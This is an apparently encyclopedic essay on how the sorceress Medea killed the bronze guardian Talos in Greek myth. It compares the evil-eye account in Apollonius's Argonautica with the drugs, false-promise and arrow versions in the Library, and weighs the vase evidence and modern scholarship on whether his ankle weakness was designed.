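# How Medea destroyed Talos, and whether his weak point was designed

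## Talos, Medea and the ancient sources

Talos, in Greek myth, was a bronze man who guarded Crete. He circled the island three times a day, threw stones at ships that tried to land, and died when the hero Jason's ship, the Argo, reached Crete on its way home. The two main written accounts of his death agree on these points. Ancient writers variously say he was killed by a look from the sorceress Medea, her drugs, a false promise she made him, or another man's arrow. Several place his one weak point at the ankle, where something closed a vein. Some modern readers, most prominently the classicist Adrienne Mayor, treat the closed vein as a design weakness that Medea saw how to exploit. How well this reading fits depends on which ancient account one uses, and the accounts are centuries apart and very different kinds of evidence.

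### The landing on Crete

The *Argonautica*, Apollonius of Rhodes's epic about Jason's voyage from the third century BC, gives the fullest account. In R. C. Seaton's English translation (available from Project Gutenberg), the Argonauts, the crew of the Argo, approach Crete from Libya. When the wind drops at nightfall, they row through that night, the next day and into a second night, until they sight the island of Carpathus. From there they cross to the haven of Dicte, a Cretan harbour. Talos is on the cliff above it, breaking off rocks to stop them from mooring. Thirsty and in pain, they back the ship away, and they would have left Crete if Medea had not offered to deal with him.

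*The Bloody Syrinx* (Knierim, 2026), a study of this scene, explains why the crew could not try another bay. They needed drinking water, even if they still had food, and Talos circled Crete three times a day, so he could reach them wherever they came ashore. After Talos dies, the Argonauts sleep on the island, build a shrine to Athena at dawn, draw water and row on. The episode takes up about fifty lines near the end of the poem. *Magic, Wonder and Scientific Explanation in Apollonius* (Powers, 2002) describes it as the last serious challenge of the fourth and final book.

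Jason led the expedition that sailed to Colchis, at the far end of the Black Sea, to bring back the Golden Fleece. Medea, a sorceress and the daughter of King Aeetes of Colchis, helped Jason, fled with him and married him on the way home. Minos was the king of Crete, Europa was his mother, and Hephaestus was the god of the forge. Apollonius has Zeus give Talos to Europa as a guardian for Crete, while other writers had Hephaestus give him to Minos. This difference bears on whether anyone made Talos at all. The archer in the remaining version of Talos's death is Poeas, one of Jason's crew.

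Modern writers usually call Talos a giant. No ancient author does so outright, though Apollonius comes close when he compares the falling Talos to a huge pine that woodcutters have left half-cut.

Talos also appears in Greek tradition outside the story of the Argonauts, and Cook (1914) collected much of this material in *The Sun as a Bronze Man*. The poet Simonides, who died around 468 BC, connected Talos with Sardinia. According to one report of his poem, Talos leapt into a fire and then clasped Sardinians to his chest until they died. Silver coins struck by the Cretan city of Phaistos in the fourth century BC show him as a winged young man, with one stone in the air and another ready in his left hand. In the dialogue *Minos*, which ancient readers credited to Plato, Talos is an ordinary human official who toured the Cretan villages three times a year with the laws on bronze tablets. Apollonius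 therefore had more than one version of Talos to choose from, though none of this material concerns his death.

### Ichor and other terms

Ichor is the fluid that runs in the veins of the gods in place of blood. The classic passage is in the fifth book of Homer's *Iliad*. The goddess Athena gives the Greek warrior Diomedes the power to tell gods from mortals on the battlefield and allows him to wound only Aphrodite. He stabs her at the base of the palm, and ichor flows out. Homer explains that the gods have no blood and are called immortal because they eat no bread and drink no wine. Some seventy lines later, Aphrodite's mother, Dione, wipes the ichor away, and the wound proves slight. Homer uses the word in this sense only in these two places.

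Later Greeks took the word "ichor" as a mark of divinity. Plutarch has the wounded Alexander the Great point out to those around him that he is bleeding blood, not ichor. The word also meant the watery discharge of a wound or ulcer, and the Christian writer Clement of Alexandria deliberately conflated the two meanings to argue that the Greek gods were mortal and disgusting.

Both Apollonius and the later handbook known as the *Library* say that Talos has ichor in his body. The notes on the passage in Dickinson College Commentaries, an online series of annotated classical texts, define ichor as what flows in the gods "and giants such as Talos". Although Talos shares this fluid with the gods, he dies when he loses it, whereas Aphrodite loses some and recovers within the same scene.

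The ichor escapes at the ankle, where a thin membrane seals the vein in Apollonius and a bronze nail seals it in the *Library*. The two are easy to confuse in summary, but the difference matters to whether the weak point was designed, because someone must have put a nail there.

Apollonius makes Talos the last survivor of the bronze race, which comes from Hesiod's *Works and Days*, a poem of about 700 BC. Hesiod divides the past into a series of peoples, and the bronze race is an early, violent one that sprang from ash trees and died out before the age of heroes. The evil eye is the belief that a hostile or envious look can itself do harm at a distance. The belief is very widespread, and Knierim notes that people generally connect it with envy or hatred.

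### The sources and their dates

The oldest evidence for the death of Talos at the Argonauts' hands comes from three surviving painted vases, all Athenian kraters (large bowls for mixing wine with water) found in Italy, at Ruvo, Spina and Montesarchio. The Classical Art Research Centre at Oxford dates the Ruvo krater, the best known, to about 400–390 BC, and the Spina fragment to 425–375 BC (record *217532, ATHENIAN, Ferrara, Museo Nazionale di Spina, 3092*). Handbooks often call the vases fifth-century, which is a little loose. The Spina record also notes the last letters of Medea's name at the far left of the scene, so she is certainly present.

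The identification of the Montesarchio krater is less certain, because it carries no such label and scholars have disagreed about its subject. Robertson (1977) recounts in *The Death of Talos* that the first publication, in 1972, identified the scene as the medical treatment of Philoctetes, a hero with a festering foot. Albin Lesky reinterpreted it a year later as the death of Talos, and the excavator then returned to the Philoctetes interpretation. Robertson agreed with Lesky, though he knew the vase only from photographs and descriptions. Most later writers accept that it shows Talos. Knierim dates two Athenian vases that show a bolt in the ankle to 440–400 BC. The Montesarchio krater is a clearer candidate for one of these than the Spina fragment, on which the feet are missing.

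Sophocles, the Athenian tragedian who died in 406 BC, included Talos in his play *Daedalus*, named after the legendary craftsman. The play is lost except for fragments, which take up three pages in the standard edition. APGRD's *Sophocles' Daedalus*, an entry in Oxford's database of ancient drama, classes it as probably a satyr drama, a comic piece with a chorus of satyrs that playwrights staged alongside their tragedies. The part about the ankle comes from the scholia on Apollonius's Talos scene. Scholia are notes that ancient and medieval scholars wrote in the margins of manuscripts, and they often preserve lost versions of a story.

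Knierim summarizes those notes as describing a bolt that was Talos's fated weak point in Sophocles' play. James George Frazer, who edited the *Library* in 1921, cited the same notes for a different claim, that Sophocles seemed to have told how Talos grazed his ankle and lost his ichor. Frazer said only that this was in "one of his plays". On either reading, the vulnerable ankle was on the Athenian stage more than a century before Apollonius wrote. It is not known who attacked it in the play, or how.

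Apollonius is the only ancient author whose full narrative of Talos's death survives. He was a scholar as well as a poet, and he wrote for readers who knew the older versions and could notice where he departed from them.

The last of the main sources is the *Library*, a prose handbook that manuscripts attribute to an Apollodorus who almost certainly did not write it. Modern scholars therefore often call the author Pseudo-Apollodorus. Ancient World Magazine's *Talos, the bronze guardian* dates the book to the first or second century AD, at least two hundred years after Apollonius and perhaps five hundred after the vases. But the author compiled it from earlier books, most of which are now lost, so any of his versions may be older than the *Argonautica*.

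Frazer lists about eight other places where ancient and Byzantine authors mention Talos, from the satirist Lucian to a note on Plato's *Republic*. The most important accounts of his death follow.

| Source | Date | Agent | Means | Seal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montesarchio krater | c. 440–400 BC | Unnamed youth | Tool at the ankle | Probably a nail |
| Sophocles, *Daedalus* (lost) | Before 406 BC | Unknown | Unknown | Bolt |
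| Spina fragment | 425–375 BC | Medea and helpers | Unclear | Feet missing |
| Ruvo krater | c. 400–390 BC | Medea and helpers | Drugs or magic | Disputed |
| Apollonius, *Argonautica* | Third century BC | Medea | Evil eye | Membrane |
| *Library*, first version | First or second century AD | Medea | Drugs | Nail |
| *Library*, second version | Same | Medea | False promise | Nail |
| *Library*, third version | Same | Poeas | Arrow | Nail |

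The *Library* describes Talos's body once, before giving the versions of his death, so the nail appears in all three of its rows. The second version is the only one in which someone pulls the nail out.

### "Some say"

Those three rows come from a few lines of Greek. In *The Library* (trans. Frazer, 1921), Apollodorus presents nearly everything about Talos as hearsay. Some say he belonged to the bronze race, others that Hephaestus gave him to Minos. Apollodorus calls him a bronze man but adds that some say he was a bull. He says Medea killed Talos by her wiles and gives two reports of how, then adds that some say Poeas shot him. He does not name his sources, choose between them, or indicate which origin went with which death. The Talos that Hephaestus gave to Minos may be the same Talos who lost his nail to a false promise, but Apollodorus does not make that connection.

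Apollodorus, whose version has the nail, was not simply abridging Apollonius either. Frazer notes that the two disagree about the route. In the *Argonautica* the crew reaches Crete first and then the island of Anaphe, where Apollo rescues them from darkness. Apollodorus puts Anaphe before Crete and leaves out the long detour through Libya. Unlike the desperate crew in Apollonius, his Argonauts show no sign of thirst at Crete. They stay one night and fetch their water at the next stop, Aegina.

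Modern retellings often combine the ancient versions. Some of this is only compression. In the Classical Art Research Centre's caption to the Ruvo krater, the Argonauts destroy Talos, with Medea's help, by "tapping his vital fluid". The phrase fits both the membrane and the nail but rules out death by drugs alone. Specialists have combined the versions too. Cook kept them separate when he paraphrased the *Library*, but he described Medea on the Ruvo krater as fixing Talos with her evil eye while holding a basket of potent herbs and muttering a fatal formula. Frazer also saw a grim gaze and deadly herbs in the same figure. He took the painting as an illustration of the version in the *Library* where Medea kills by "spells", although his own translation on the same page has "drugs".

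Cook's reading is defensible if, as he believed, the painter was following a version of the story that no text preserves. That is possible, but the painting shows only a woman with a vessel looking at a collapsing man. The herbs are a guess about what the vessel holds, the evil eye is an interpretation of her expression that draws heavily on Apollonius, and a painting cannot show muttering. The popular composite goes further than Cook did, combining the gaze and the thirst from Apollonius with the nail and the promise of immortality from the *Library*. It makes a better plot than either source, but it appears in no surviving ancient account.

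## Death by the evil eye in Apollonius

Apollonius describes Talos's weak ankle before Medea says anything, so readers know where Talos can bleed when she attacks. Apollonius gives no sign that Medea knows this too.

### Medea's offer

In a five-line speech (4.1654–1658), Medea says she believes that she alone can overcome "this man, whoever he is", even if his body is bronze all through, but only if he does not have unending life. She tells the crew to hold the ship calmly out of range of the rocks until he gives way to her. The notes in Dickinson College Commentaries call the speech blunt and matter-of-fact, and treat it as an unusual offer of single combat in the manner of the *Iliad*.

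Medea's "whoever he is" may suggest that she cannot identify her opponent, though it might only express a fighter's scorn. In the fifth book of the *Iliad*, the Trojan Aeneas uses much the same words about someone he cannot identify. He urges the archer Pandarus to shoot the man, whoever he is, who is killing so many Trojans, unless he is some angry god. The man turns out to be Diomedes. Medea likewise does not name her opponent and allows that he may be more than mortal.

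The word for "bronze all through" also comes from Homer. In the twentieth book of the *Iliad*, Aeneas says that Achilles would not easily beat him in a fair fight, even if Achilles claims to be all bronze. That exaggeration is almost literally true of Talos, except at the ankle, which Medea doesn't mention. She is prepared to take on a body with no soft part. If she had known about the vein, she could have reassured the frightened crew more easily by telling them, and she had no obvious reason to keep quiet. This is an argument from silence, and a sorceress in an epic may know things she does not mention. Still, everything she does next is consistent with her having no particular part of his body in mind.

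Medea needs Talos to be mortal, but she doesn't know that he is until he dies. The Greek word for the kind of life he must not have is *akamatos*, literally "unwearying". Some thirty lines later, Apollonius uses the same adjective for the feet on which the dying Talos sways, which are tireless even though his life can end.

### The veil, the songs and the gaze

The crew rows out of range and waits to see what Medea will do. She holds a fold of her purple robe over both cheeks and goes up on deck, while Jason leads her by the hand between the rowing benches.

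Knierim collects several explanations of the veil. Matthew Dickie, in his 1990 article *Talos Bewitched*, argued that Medea covers her face to protect the Argonauts from her eyes, and cited ancient parallels. Francis Vian, who edited the poem, thought the veil also helped her concentrate. Guido Paduano noted how people performing magic separate themselves from ordinary space.

Other passages support the idea of protection. Buxton notes in *How Medea Moves* that when Medea drives through her home town in Book 3, the people make way and avoid her eyes. In Book 4 the sorceress Circe recognises Medea as a relative by the golden flash of her eyes, which all descendants of the Sun share. The robe also suggests protection. According to the notes in Dickinson College Commentaries, its Homeric model is two lines in the fifth book of the *Iliad*, where Aphrodite holds a fold of her robe in front of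 her son Aeneas to shield him from Greek weapons, shortly before Diomedes wounds her.

On deck, Medea kneels and calls on the Keres, the spirits of death, three times in song and three times in prayer. Apollonius describes them as eaters of life and swift hounds of Hades that circle through the air and attack the living.

Earlier in Book 4, Medea had called on Sleep and the queen of the underworld to overcome the dragon that guarded the Golden Fleece. Lovatt, in *Apollonius Rhodius Argonautica 4 and the epic gaze*, says her power in that scene lies as much in her words as in her eyes. The dragon had the powerful, sleepless gaze, and Medea used sound, touch and scent against it, whereas she attacks Talos with her own gaze.

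Her drugs are also missing. Powers remarks in *Magic, wonder and Scientific Explanation in Apollonius* that Medea abandons the box of potions that has helped her magic until now. Yet Apollonius calls her *polypharmakos*, "of many drugs", just as Talos gives way. Marco Fantuzzi notes that this is also the first epithet she receives in the poem, before Apollonius has named her. The epithet may therefore describe her reputation more than what she is doing on the deck.

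Apollonius does not say that the Keres answer Medea's prayers. After the last prayer, Medea is the subject of every verb. She sets her mind on evil, bewitches the eyes of Talos with her own hostile eyes, gnashes out bitter anger against him and, in her fury, sends out phantoms. The adjective for these phantoms can mean either "destructive" or "unseen", and Knierim's translation keeps both meanings. Knierim also assumes that Talos can see them. Apollonius never says what they look like.

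### From the gaze to the ankle

The narrator breaks off to address Zeus, amazed that disease and wounds are not the only causes of death and that someone can harm us from a distance. The notes in Dickinson College Commentaries describe this as mock astonishment, while Knierim calls it an exclamation of horror. A learned poet could mean both. By writing "us", Apollonius includes himself and his readers among those who could be attacked this way.

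Apollonius then says that Talos, although he was bronze, gave way to Medea's power. The Greek repeats the language of her earlier request that the crew hold the ship until Talos should "give way to be overcome".

Apollonius mentions the ankle only after this. As Talos heaves up heavy stones to keep the Argonauts from the anchorage, he grazes it on a sharp point of rock. Apollonius joins this sentence to the previous one with *de*, a light connective that means little more than "and". He does not use "because" or "so that", or say that the spell made Talos stumble.

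In Powers's account, Medea's anger magically befuddles Talos, so he loses his balance and scrapes his ankle. This is a reasonable way to connect the events, but it adds an earlier loss of balance to the Greek, where Talos begins to sway only after the ichor is running out.

Apollonius evidently means that the gaze kills Talos, and that the graze is how it does so. Someone could argue instead that the gaze merely comes before the graze, since Talos was breaking off rocks before Medea began and was still lifting them afterwards, and a person working among jagged rocks may well graze an ankle. But the cry to Zeus would then make no sense, because nobody would have harmed anyone from a distance. Apollonius also reports Talos's defeat by Medea before he mentions the injury.

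Apollonius does not explain how Medea's spell led Talos to graze his ankle. Talos may have been dazed, frightened or distracted. He may also have been throwing stones at something that was not there, since the crew had already pulled out of range and no ship was trying to reach the anchorage. This last suggestion is attractive, but Apollonius does not confirm it.

Medea aimed at Talos's eyes, and his own movement brought his ankle against the rock. The injury looks like an accident by itself, but like an attack once Medea's part in it is considered. For her magic to kill him, he had to have a weak point, but she did not have to know what it was.

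The ichor runs out "like melting lead", and Talos cannot stand on his crag for long. Apollonius compares him to a pine that woodcutters left half-cut when they went home. During the night the wind shakes the tree until it snaps at the base and falls. Talos, too, sways for a while on his tireless feet and then, his strength gone, falls with an enormous crash.

Homer often compares dying warriors to falling trees, so the same comparison gives Talos a hero's death. It also separates the damage from the fall, since the woodcutters have left by the time the tree comes down. According to the notes in Dickinson College Commentaries, the word for "strengthless" is closely associated with the feebleness of mortals. By the end of the simile, Talos has met Medea's one condition for defeating him, which was that he not be immortal.

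### Images that carry malice

Greek philosophy had a physical explanation for the kind of harm that amazes the narrator. Democritus (about 460 to 370 BC) held that everything consists of atoms and empty space. He explained sight by *eidola*, or images, thin layers of atoms that stream off the surface of things and through the air into the eye.

The main report of how Democritus applied this to the evil eye is in Plutarch's *Quaestiones Convivales*, a collection of dinner conversations from around AD 100. A guest called Gaius reminds the others that, according to Democritus, envious people send out images full of their own poisonous qualities. These images lodge in the victims and harm them in both body and mind.

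On this account, Medea first works herself into a state of hatred. The images that leave her carry that hatred across the water and into Talos's eyes. They then disturb his mind or body so badly that he injures himself. Because the images are material, the account explains how Medea can harm him from a distance.

The best evidence that Apollonius had this theory in mind is his word for the phantoms, *deikela*. A Byzantine dictionary records that Democritus used a form of the same word for an effluence that resembles the thing it comes from. In Book 1, Apollonius also uses the word for an optical image, Aphrodite's reflection in a bronze shield. The word was not unique to Democritus, since Herodotus had used it for a religious performance. But it is uncommon, and here it appears in a scene about looking and being harmed.

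Dickie and Powers both use Democritus to explain the scene, but they differ most clearly on the source of the malice. According to Knierim, Dickie connects Medea's rage with the Furies, the goddesses of vengeance, whom she takes into herself. One of the Furies is Megaera, and Apollonius's verb for "bewitched" is *megairo*, which usually means to envy or begrudge and does not mean "enchant" in Homer.

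Powers describes an "extraordinary mental effort" by which Medea concentrates her rage in her face and eyes, an account that requires no god. For Dickie, the images would carry a fury that is partly divine. The two articles also pair the science with different subjects. Dickie's subtitle names paradoxography, the Hellenistic practice of collecting reports of marvels, while Powers's title names magic and wonder.

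Apollonius's lines partly support each of them. Medea does set her own mind on evil, as Powers stresses, but she first spends several lines kneeling in prayer to the spirits of death. Democritus's physics can account for the phantoms and the distance, but it does not require these prayers and so leaves the first half of the ritual unexplained.

Plutarch wrote more than three hundred years after Apollonius, and his speakers do not simply repeat Democritus. In *Salient Features of Evil Eye Belief and Practice* (2016), John H. Elliott notes that Dickie later saw Plutarch's discussion as a mixture of Democritus and ideas from Aristotle's school. Some of what Plutarch's speakers say may therefore not have been current in the third century BC.

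In Democritus's account of ordinary sight, images come from the object and the viewer's eye receives them. Elliott cites Thomas Rakoczy's finding that, for Democritus, harmful emissions came from a person's whole body, not just the eyes. Plutarch thought it probable that effluvia pass out chiefly through the eye, so Medea's hostile eyes fit his theory better than Democritus's. Talos's eyes do suit Democritus's theory very well, because the images would enter through them, and the attack would work because Talos is looking at Medea.

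Plutarch's translators disagree about what Democritus believed. In the English edition that William Goodwin published in 1874, the images themselves are "not altogether void of sense or force". In Elliott's version, the envious people send them out "not altogether unconsciously or unintentionally". Goodwin's edition makes the images half alive, while Elliott's wording describes only the sender. Plutarch's reply supports the first reading. He says that he has denied the images only life and will, and jokes that he did not want to frighten the company with thinking phantoms so close to midnight. Medea's phantoms would fit easily into that kind of story.

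Medea's attack is an odd case of the evil eye. Much of the conversation in Plutarch concerns unintended harm. Some fathers are said to endanger their own children by looking at them, and a handsome man called Eutelidas falls ill after admiring his reflection in a river. Children are the usual victims, because their bodies are weak.

Medea acts on purpose, against a bronze man whom, as Knierim observes, she has no normal reason to hate. She has to summon the hatred first. The nearest match in Plutarch is the Thibaeans, a people from near Pontus, on the Black Sea. Citing the third-century BC historian Phylarchus, Plutarch says their glance, breath and speech could make even adults waste away. So Phylarchus was reporting that people from the Black Sea could kill with a look at roughly the time Apollonius was writing about a sorceress from the same region.

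### Whether Medea was right to kill him

Scholars have long disagreed about how Apollonius wants readers to judge the killing, and Knierim sets out the two sides. Hermann Fränkel argued in 1968 that Medea acts unselfishly to help an exhausted crew. In his view, she uses hatred for as long as she needs it, and her character does not permanently change. Anatole Mori holds that she is right to act because Talos attacked "without provocation". Paduano also saw the act as positive, though not as necessary.

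On the other side, Amy Rose argues that Talos is doing his duty and that readers would identify with him as a victim. Barbara Pavlock calls his death a "misfortune" and Medea "destructive to society". Fantuzzi maintains that Apollonius rejects her dark magic, her passions and her unnecessary attack. According to the abstract of Fantuzzi (2008), *Which Magic, which Eros?*, Apollonius treats Medea's magic with sympathy while it helps the expedition succeed, then presents what she does on her own initiative more and more negatively. Talos dies long after Jason has won the fleece.

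Paduano and Fantuzzi agree that the killing was unnecessary but judge it in opposite ways. It may have been necessary, because the thirsty crew had no other way to reach water on Crete, and Fränkel has a good case as a matter of survival.

Mori's argument is weaker. The Argonauts have done nothing to Talos, but his task is to keep strange ships away. *Real Monsters in Apollonius Rhodius’ Argonautica*, a conference abstract, lists him with the dragon of the fleece and with Ladon, the serpent that watched over the golden apples. Travellers can predict what such guardians will do. No one in the crew tries to talk to him, although at Lemnos, early in the voyage, the Argonauts sent a herald ahead to ask permission to land. Talos is already throwing rocks when they arrive at Crete, which may be excuse enough, but Medea addresses her speech only to her own side.

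Fränkel's claim about Medea's character is hard to test because she does not act again in the poem. Apollonius's readers knew what came next from Euripides' tragedy *Medea*, in which Jason leaves her for a Corinthian princess and she kills the princess and her own children. Several critics find signs of the later Medea in this scene. Maria Pavlou sees Medea's direct stare at Talos as the end of a gradual loss of shame. Pavlou also connects the pine in the simile with the *Medea*, where Euripides compares the flesh dripping from the poisoned princess to pine resin.

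The language of the scene leans towards Medea's critics. Apollonius writes that she sets her mind on evil, has his narrator recoil, and gives Talos a fall worthy of a warrior at Troy. But the crew needs water and gets it, which helps her defenders' case. Apollonius may want his readers to be glad of the rescue but afraid of Medea. Knierim comes close to this view, calling the killing useful for the moment and Medea's uncontrolled power disastrous in the long run.

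### The bride and the Cyclops

Sarah Cassidy's 2018 article, *Wedding Imagery in the Talos Episode*, interprets the veil and Jason's hand as signs of a wedding. A Greek bride wore a veil, and in vase paintings the groom often leads her by the wrist or hand. According to Knierim's summary, Cassidy argues that the scene completes a series of wedding images in Books 3 and 4, which Apollonius uses to connect the innocent girl of his own poem with the frightening woman of Euripides. The membrane over Talos's vein also fits this imagery, because the Greek word for it, *hymen*, is associated with weddings too.

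Earlier in Book 4, the goddess Hera reveals that Medea will marry Achilles in the Elysian Fields after death. Cassidy takes Talos as a stand-in for Achilles, so in her reading Jason leads Medea towards a second husband as well as an enemy. She sees Medea's destruction of Talos through his heel as a bad sign for both husbands, Jason and Achilles.

The veil and the hand are easy to accept as bridal. The link with Achilles is less secure if it depends on the heel. Vase painters had shown an arrow in Achilles' foot centuries before Apollonius, but the earliest surviving text in which his mother dips him in the Styx, the river of the underworld, is by Statius, a Roman poet of the first century AD. Medea's phrase "bronze all through" is better evidence for Cassidy's comparison, because Homer's Aeneas had used it of Achilles.

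Talos's rock-throwing has a different model, the Cyclops Polyphemus, who hurls pieces of mountain at Odysseus's ship in the ninth book of the *Odyssey* after Odysseus has blinded him. The notes in Dickinson College Commentaries contrast the two crews, since Odysseus's men row away furiously, whereas the Argonauts can stay calm because Medea has told them to. Odysseus also uses *metis*, or cunning, against Polyphemus, as Medea does against Talos. Cassidy adds a contrast in Talos's favour, since he throws his rocks to defend an island and Polyphemus throws his for revenge.

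Knierim's own argument concerns another version of Polyphemus, the young Cyclops hopelessly in love with the sea nymph Galatea. Theocritus, a poet of the third century BC, wrote two poems about him. In one, Theocritus tells his friend Nicias, a doctor, that the only medicine for love is the Muses. His proof is Polyphemus, who eases his longing with song. Nicias wrote a poem in reply, and Callimachus, another leading poet of the time, took up the same idea in an epigram.

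Knierim argues that Apollonius brings Polyphemus, Theocritus's gentle, singing Cyclops, into the Talos scene so that Medea can destroy him. Medea also sings, but her songs call up death, and unlike Polyphemus she never learns to cure her own unhappiness. Knierim's evidence includes two puns. The word for Talos's vein, *syrinx*, also means the panpipes that Theocritus's Cyclops plays, and the phrase for "thin membrane" can also mean "refined wedding song".

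Both nouns are also medical terms that suit a description of a body, so Knierim is too confident that the position of these phrases, at the start of successive lines, effectively rules out chance. The verb for "melting" is a better clue. Apollonius uses it only three times in the poem, and Talos and Medea are the only characters who melt. In Book 3 Medea melts with love for Jason like dew on roses in the morning sun, and in Book 4 Talos's ichor runs like melting lead. Theocritus often uses the same verb for people who waste away with love. But Plutarch uses it for the victims of the Thibaeans, so it also suits the evil eye, and a reader could explain Talos's melting without any love story.

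The parallel between the eyes is more convincing. Odysseus defeats Polyphemus through his eye, and in Theocritus Polyphemus had already fallen in love with Galatea when he saw her. Medea defeats Talos through his eyes, and she had fallen in love with Jason through her own. Knierim builds on Richard Hunter's 1993 observation that Talos and Polyphemus are both vulnerable through their eyes.

A line in Theocritus's sixth poem supports the connection more directly. A herdsman, singing as Polyphemus, says that he admired his reflection in the sea and spat three times on his chest to ward off the evil eye. Elliott cites the line as an example of people who fear bewitching themselves. Like Talos, Polyphemus is a giant, but he knows that a look can harm him and takes precautions, while Talos takes none. Knierim concludes that sight itself is Talos's weak point, a second vulnerability besides the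 ankle and the only one that Medea attacks.

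## Death by drugs, false promise or arrow in Apollodorus

Apollonius describes Talos's death in more than thirty lines. Apollodorus gives three different versions of it in two sentences, and none of them includes the evil eye. He knew of Apollonius's version of the voyage, because he cites "Apollonius in the *Argonautica*" for a variant a few pages earlier, in the story of the Harpies. Frazer's introduction also singles out the poem as a book Apollodorus followed closely. Apollodorus may have left out the evil eye because readers could find it in a famous epic, or because he thought mentioning the drugs was enough.

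### Two sentences of Greek

The first sentence begins *exapatetheis de hypo Medeias apethanen*, "deceived by Medea, he died". The verb *exapatao* means to deceive thoroughly. Frazer's translation attributes the death to "the wiles of Medea", which conveys the sense without translating the verb directly. Apollodorus states in his own voice that Medea deceived Talos and that he died, but reports the drugs, the false promise and, in the second sentence, the arrow as hearsay.

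Frazer did not count this arrangement as a preference for Medea, though the arrow might look like an afterthought. He found that Apollodorus chooses between competing versions only twice in the whole work, on where the apples of the Hesperides grew and on who judged the contest between Athena and Poseidon for Attica. The words for "some", *enioi* and *tines*, do not show a preference either, since they can mean many writers or a couple.

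Frazer also complained that Apollodorus uses so many participles that they clog his sentences. The sentence about Medea is a good example, with five (deceived, having thrown in, having promised, having taken out, having flowed out). A Greek participle need not show whether one action caused another, helped it along or merely came first, so the sentence leaves unclear much of what modern readers want to know about the death of Talos.

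### Madness

In the first version Medea kills Talos *dia pharmakon*, "by means of drugs", having "thrown madness into him". A *pharmakon* can be a medicine, a poison or a charm, which explains why Frazer wavered between "drugs" and "spells". Apollodorus's other uses of the word in Medea's story favour "drugs". She gives Jason a *pharmakon* to rub on his shield, spear and body before he faces the fire-breathing bulls, and she later soaks a robe in *pharmaka* to burn his new bride. Both are substances that touch a body. She also uses *pharmaka* to put the dragon guarding the fleece to sleep, though Apollodorus does not say how she gave them to either the dragon or Talos.

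Apollodorus also doesn't say how the madness led to death. Earlier in the same chapter, Hera's anger drives King Athamas mad, and he shoots his own son with an arrow, but Athamas survives his madness. Something must have happened to Talos between losing his mind and dying. He could have fallen from a cliff or pulled out his own nail, but Apollodorus mentions neither. He leaves the ankle, nail and ichor out of this version, so a storyteller could use it for a Talos with no weak point.

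The opening word, "deceived", suits the drugs less well than the promise. Medea may have tricked Talos into taking the drugs, or the deception may be the delusion that followed. Apollodorus may also have chosen a word that fitted the promise and used it for both. Cook kept the deception in his paraphrase, in which Talos dies by Medea's "guile" whichever method she used. Smith, in *A Dictionary of Greek and Roman biography and mythology*, left out both the deception and the drugs, and wrote that Medea drove Talos mad "by her magic powers".

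Apollodorus more likely took this version from a separate source than from Apollonius, although Smith's wording makes it sound like Apollonius. Apollonius's Medea uses no drugs in the scene, despite her epithet. If Apollodorus was summarizing him, he left out the gaze, the rock and the ichor, and added a method that Apollonius's Medea does not use.

### The promise

In the second version, Medea kills Talos by letting all his ichor run out, "having promised to make immortal and having taken out the nail". The Greek has no "him" after "make", though only Talos can be meant. Frazer writes that she "then drew out the nail", but the Greek has *kai* ("and"), not "then". He also writes that the ichor "gushed out", but the Greek verb means only that it flowed.

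Apollodorus does not say whether Talos feared death, had ever thought about it, or asked for immortality. He also does not say whether Talos knew what the nail was for, whether he agreed to let Medea remove it, or whether she described the removal as part of the treatment.

Apollodorus says that Medea deceived Talos, so Talos believed something false, most likely her promise to make him immortal. That promise would have been pointless to someone who thought he was already immortal, so Talos presumably thought he was mortal, or let Medea persuade him that he was. This doesn't show that he feared death. We can reasonably infer that he wanted what she offered, but Apollodorus doesn't say so.

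Apollodorus's sentence fits at least two scenes. Medea may have told Talos that taking out the nail would make him immortal, so that he held still while she did it. Or the promise may only have brought her close enough to pull the nail before he understood what she was doing. Smith chose the first reading when he wrote that she removed the nail "under the pretence of making him immortal". This is the better reading, because it explains why she offered immortality and not, say, gold. But it means that Talos agreed to the removal, which Apollodorus does not say. On the next page, when Medea promises to make old Pelias young, Apollodorus does explain how she won the trust of Pelias's daughters.

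### Poeas

The third version is the shortest. Apollodorus reports that some say Talos died "shot by Poeas in the ankle" (*toxeuthenta hypo Poiantos eis to sphyron*). This version does not mention Medea, the nail or the ichor. The arrow may have knocked out the nail or pierced the vein beside it. He does not say whether Poeas was aiming at the ankle.

Poeas is best known as the father of Philoctetes, the archer with the festering foot whom the Greeks abandoned on Lemnos on their way to Troy. Apollodorus lists Poeas, son of Thaumacus, among the crew of the Argo. Apollonius leaves him out of his catalogue of the crew, so the Poeas version comes from an account of the voyage with a different crew list.

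The family owed its fame as archers to Heracles. Dying in agony, Heracles climbed onto a pyre on Mount Oeta and needed someone to light it. In Apollodorus, Poeas does so, and Heracles gives him his bow. According to Frazer's notes, which the Greek mythology website Theoi reproduces, the common account is that Philoctetes lit the pyre and received the bow himself. Philoctetes later used it at Troy to shoot Paris, the prince whose abduction of Helen had started the war.

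The order of events suggests that Poeas did not have Heracles' bow on Crete. Heracles was still alive during the voyage of the Argo, and Apollodorus names him among those who joined it. If Poeas ever owned the bow, he got it later. He therefore shot Talos with a bow of his own, and without the poisoned arrows that went with Heracles' gift. Since his arrow had no poison to kill through any scratch, it had to do its damage at the ankle.

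The closest parallel is the death of Achilles, which comes in the last part of the *Library*, a part that survives only in abridged form. In the translation on Perseids, a digital collection of classical texts, Paris and Apollo shoot Achilles "in the ankle" at the Scaean gate of Troy. The Greek matches Apollodorus's account of Talos nearly word for word, with the same verb and the same phrase for the ankle. In both stories an archer shoots down an opponent whom nobody could beat at close quarters.

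Unlike Poeas, who shoots Talos unaided, Paris has a god's help in shooting Achilles, and Apollodorus does not say that Achilles had a plugged vein. Achilles' death is therefore harder to explain, since people do not usually die of an arrow in the ankle. The late epic poet Quintus Smyrnaeus, in the translation on Theoi, has Achilles pull the arrow out himself, and only then does blood gush from the wound. Talos' death needs no such detail, because his single vein ends at the ankle.

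### What each killer needs

The three methods make very different demands on the killer and on Talos.

| Version | Distance | Knowledge of the ankle | What Talos must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drugs | Not stated | None | Perhaps take them |
| Promise | Within reach of the nail | Where the nail is and what it holds in | Believe Medea and let her come close |
| Arrow | Bowshot | Enough to aim, unless the hit was lucky | Nothing |

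The false promise is the hardest version to picture. Apollodorus says that Talos was keeping the Argonauts from landing and throwing stones at the ship, and a sentence later Medea has her hand on his ankle, without explaining how she reached him. Ancient World Magazine guesses that some of the crew "somehow" got ashore and made a plan. Medea could equally have called out her offer from the deck and waited for Talos to come down to the water. Either way, she had to talk to him before she could touch him, so this is the only version in which Talos must understand speech.

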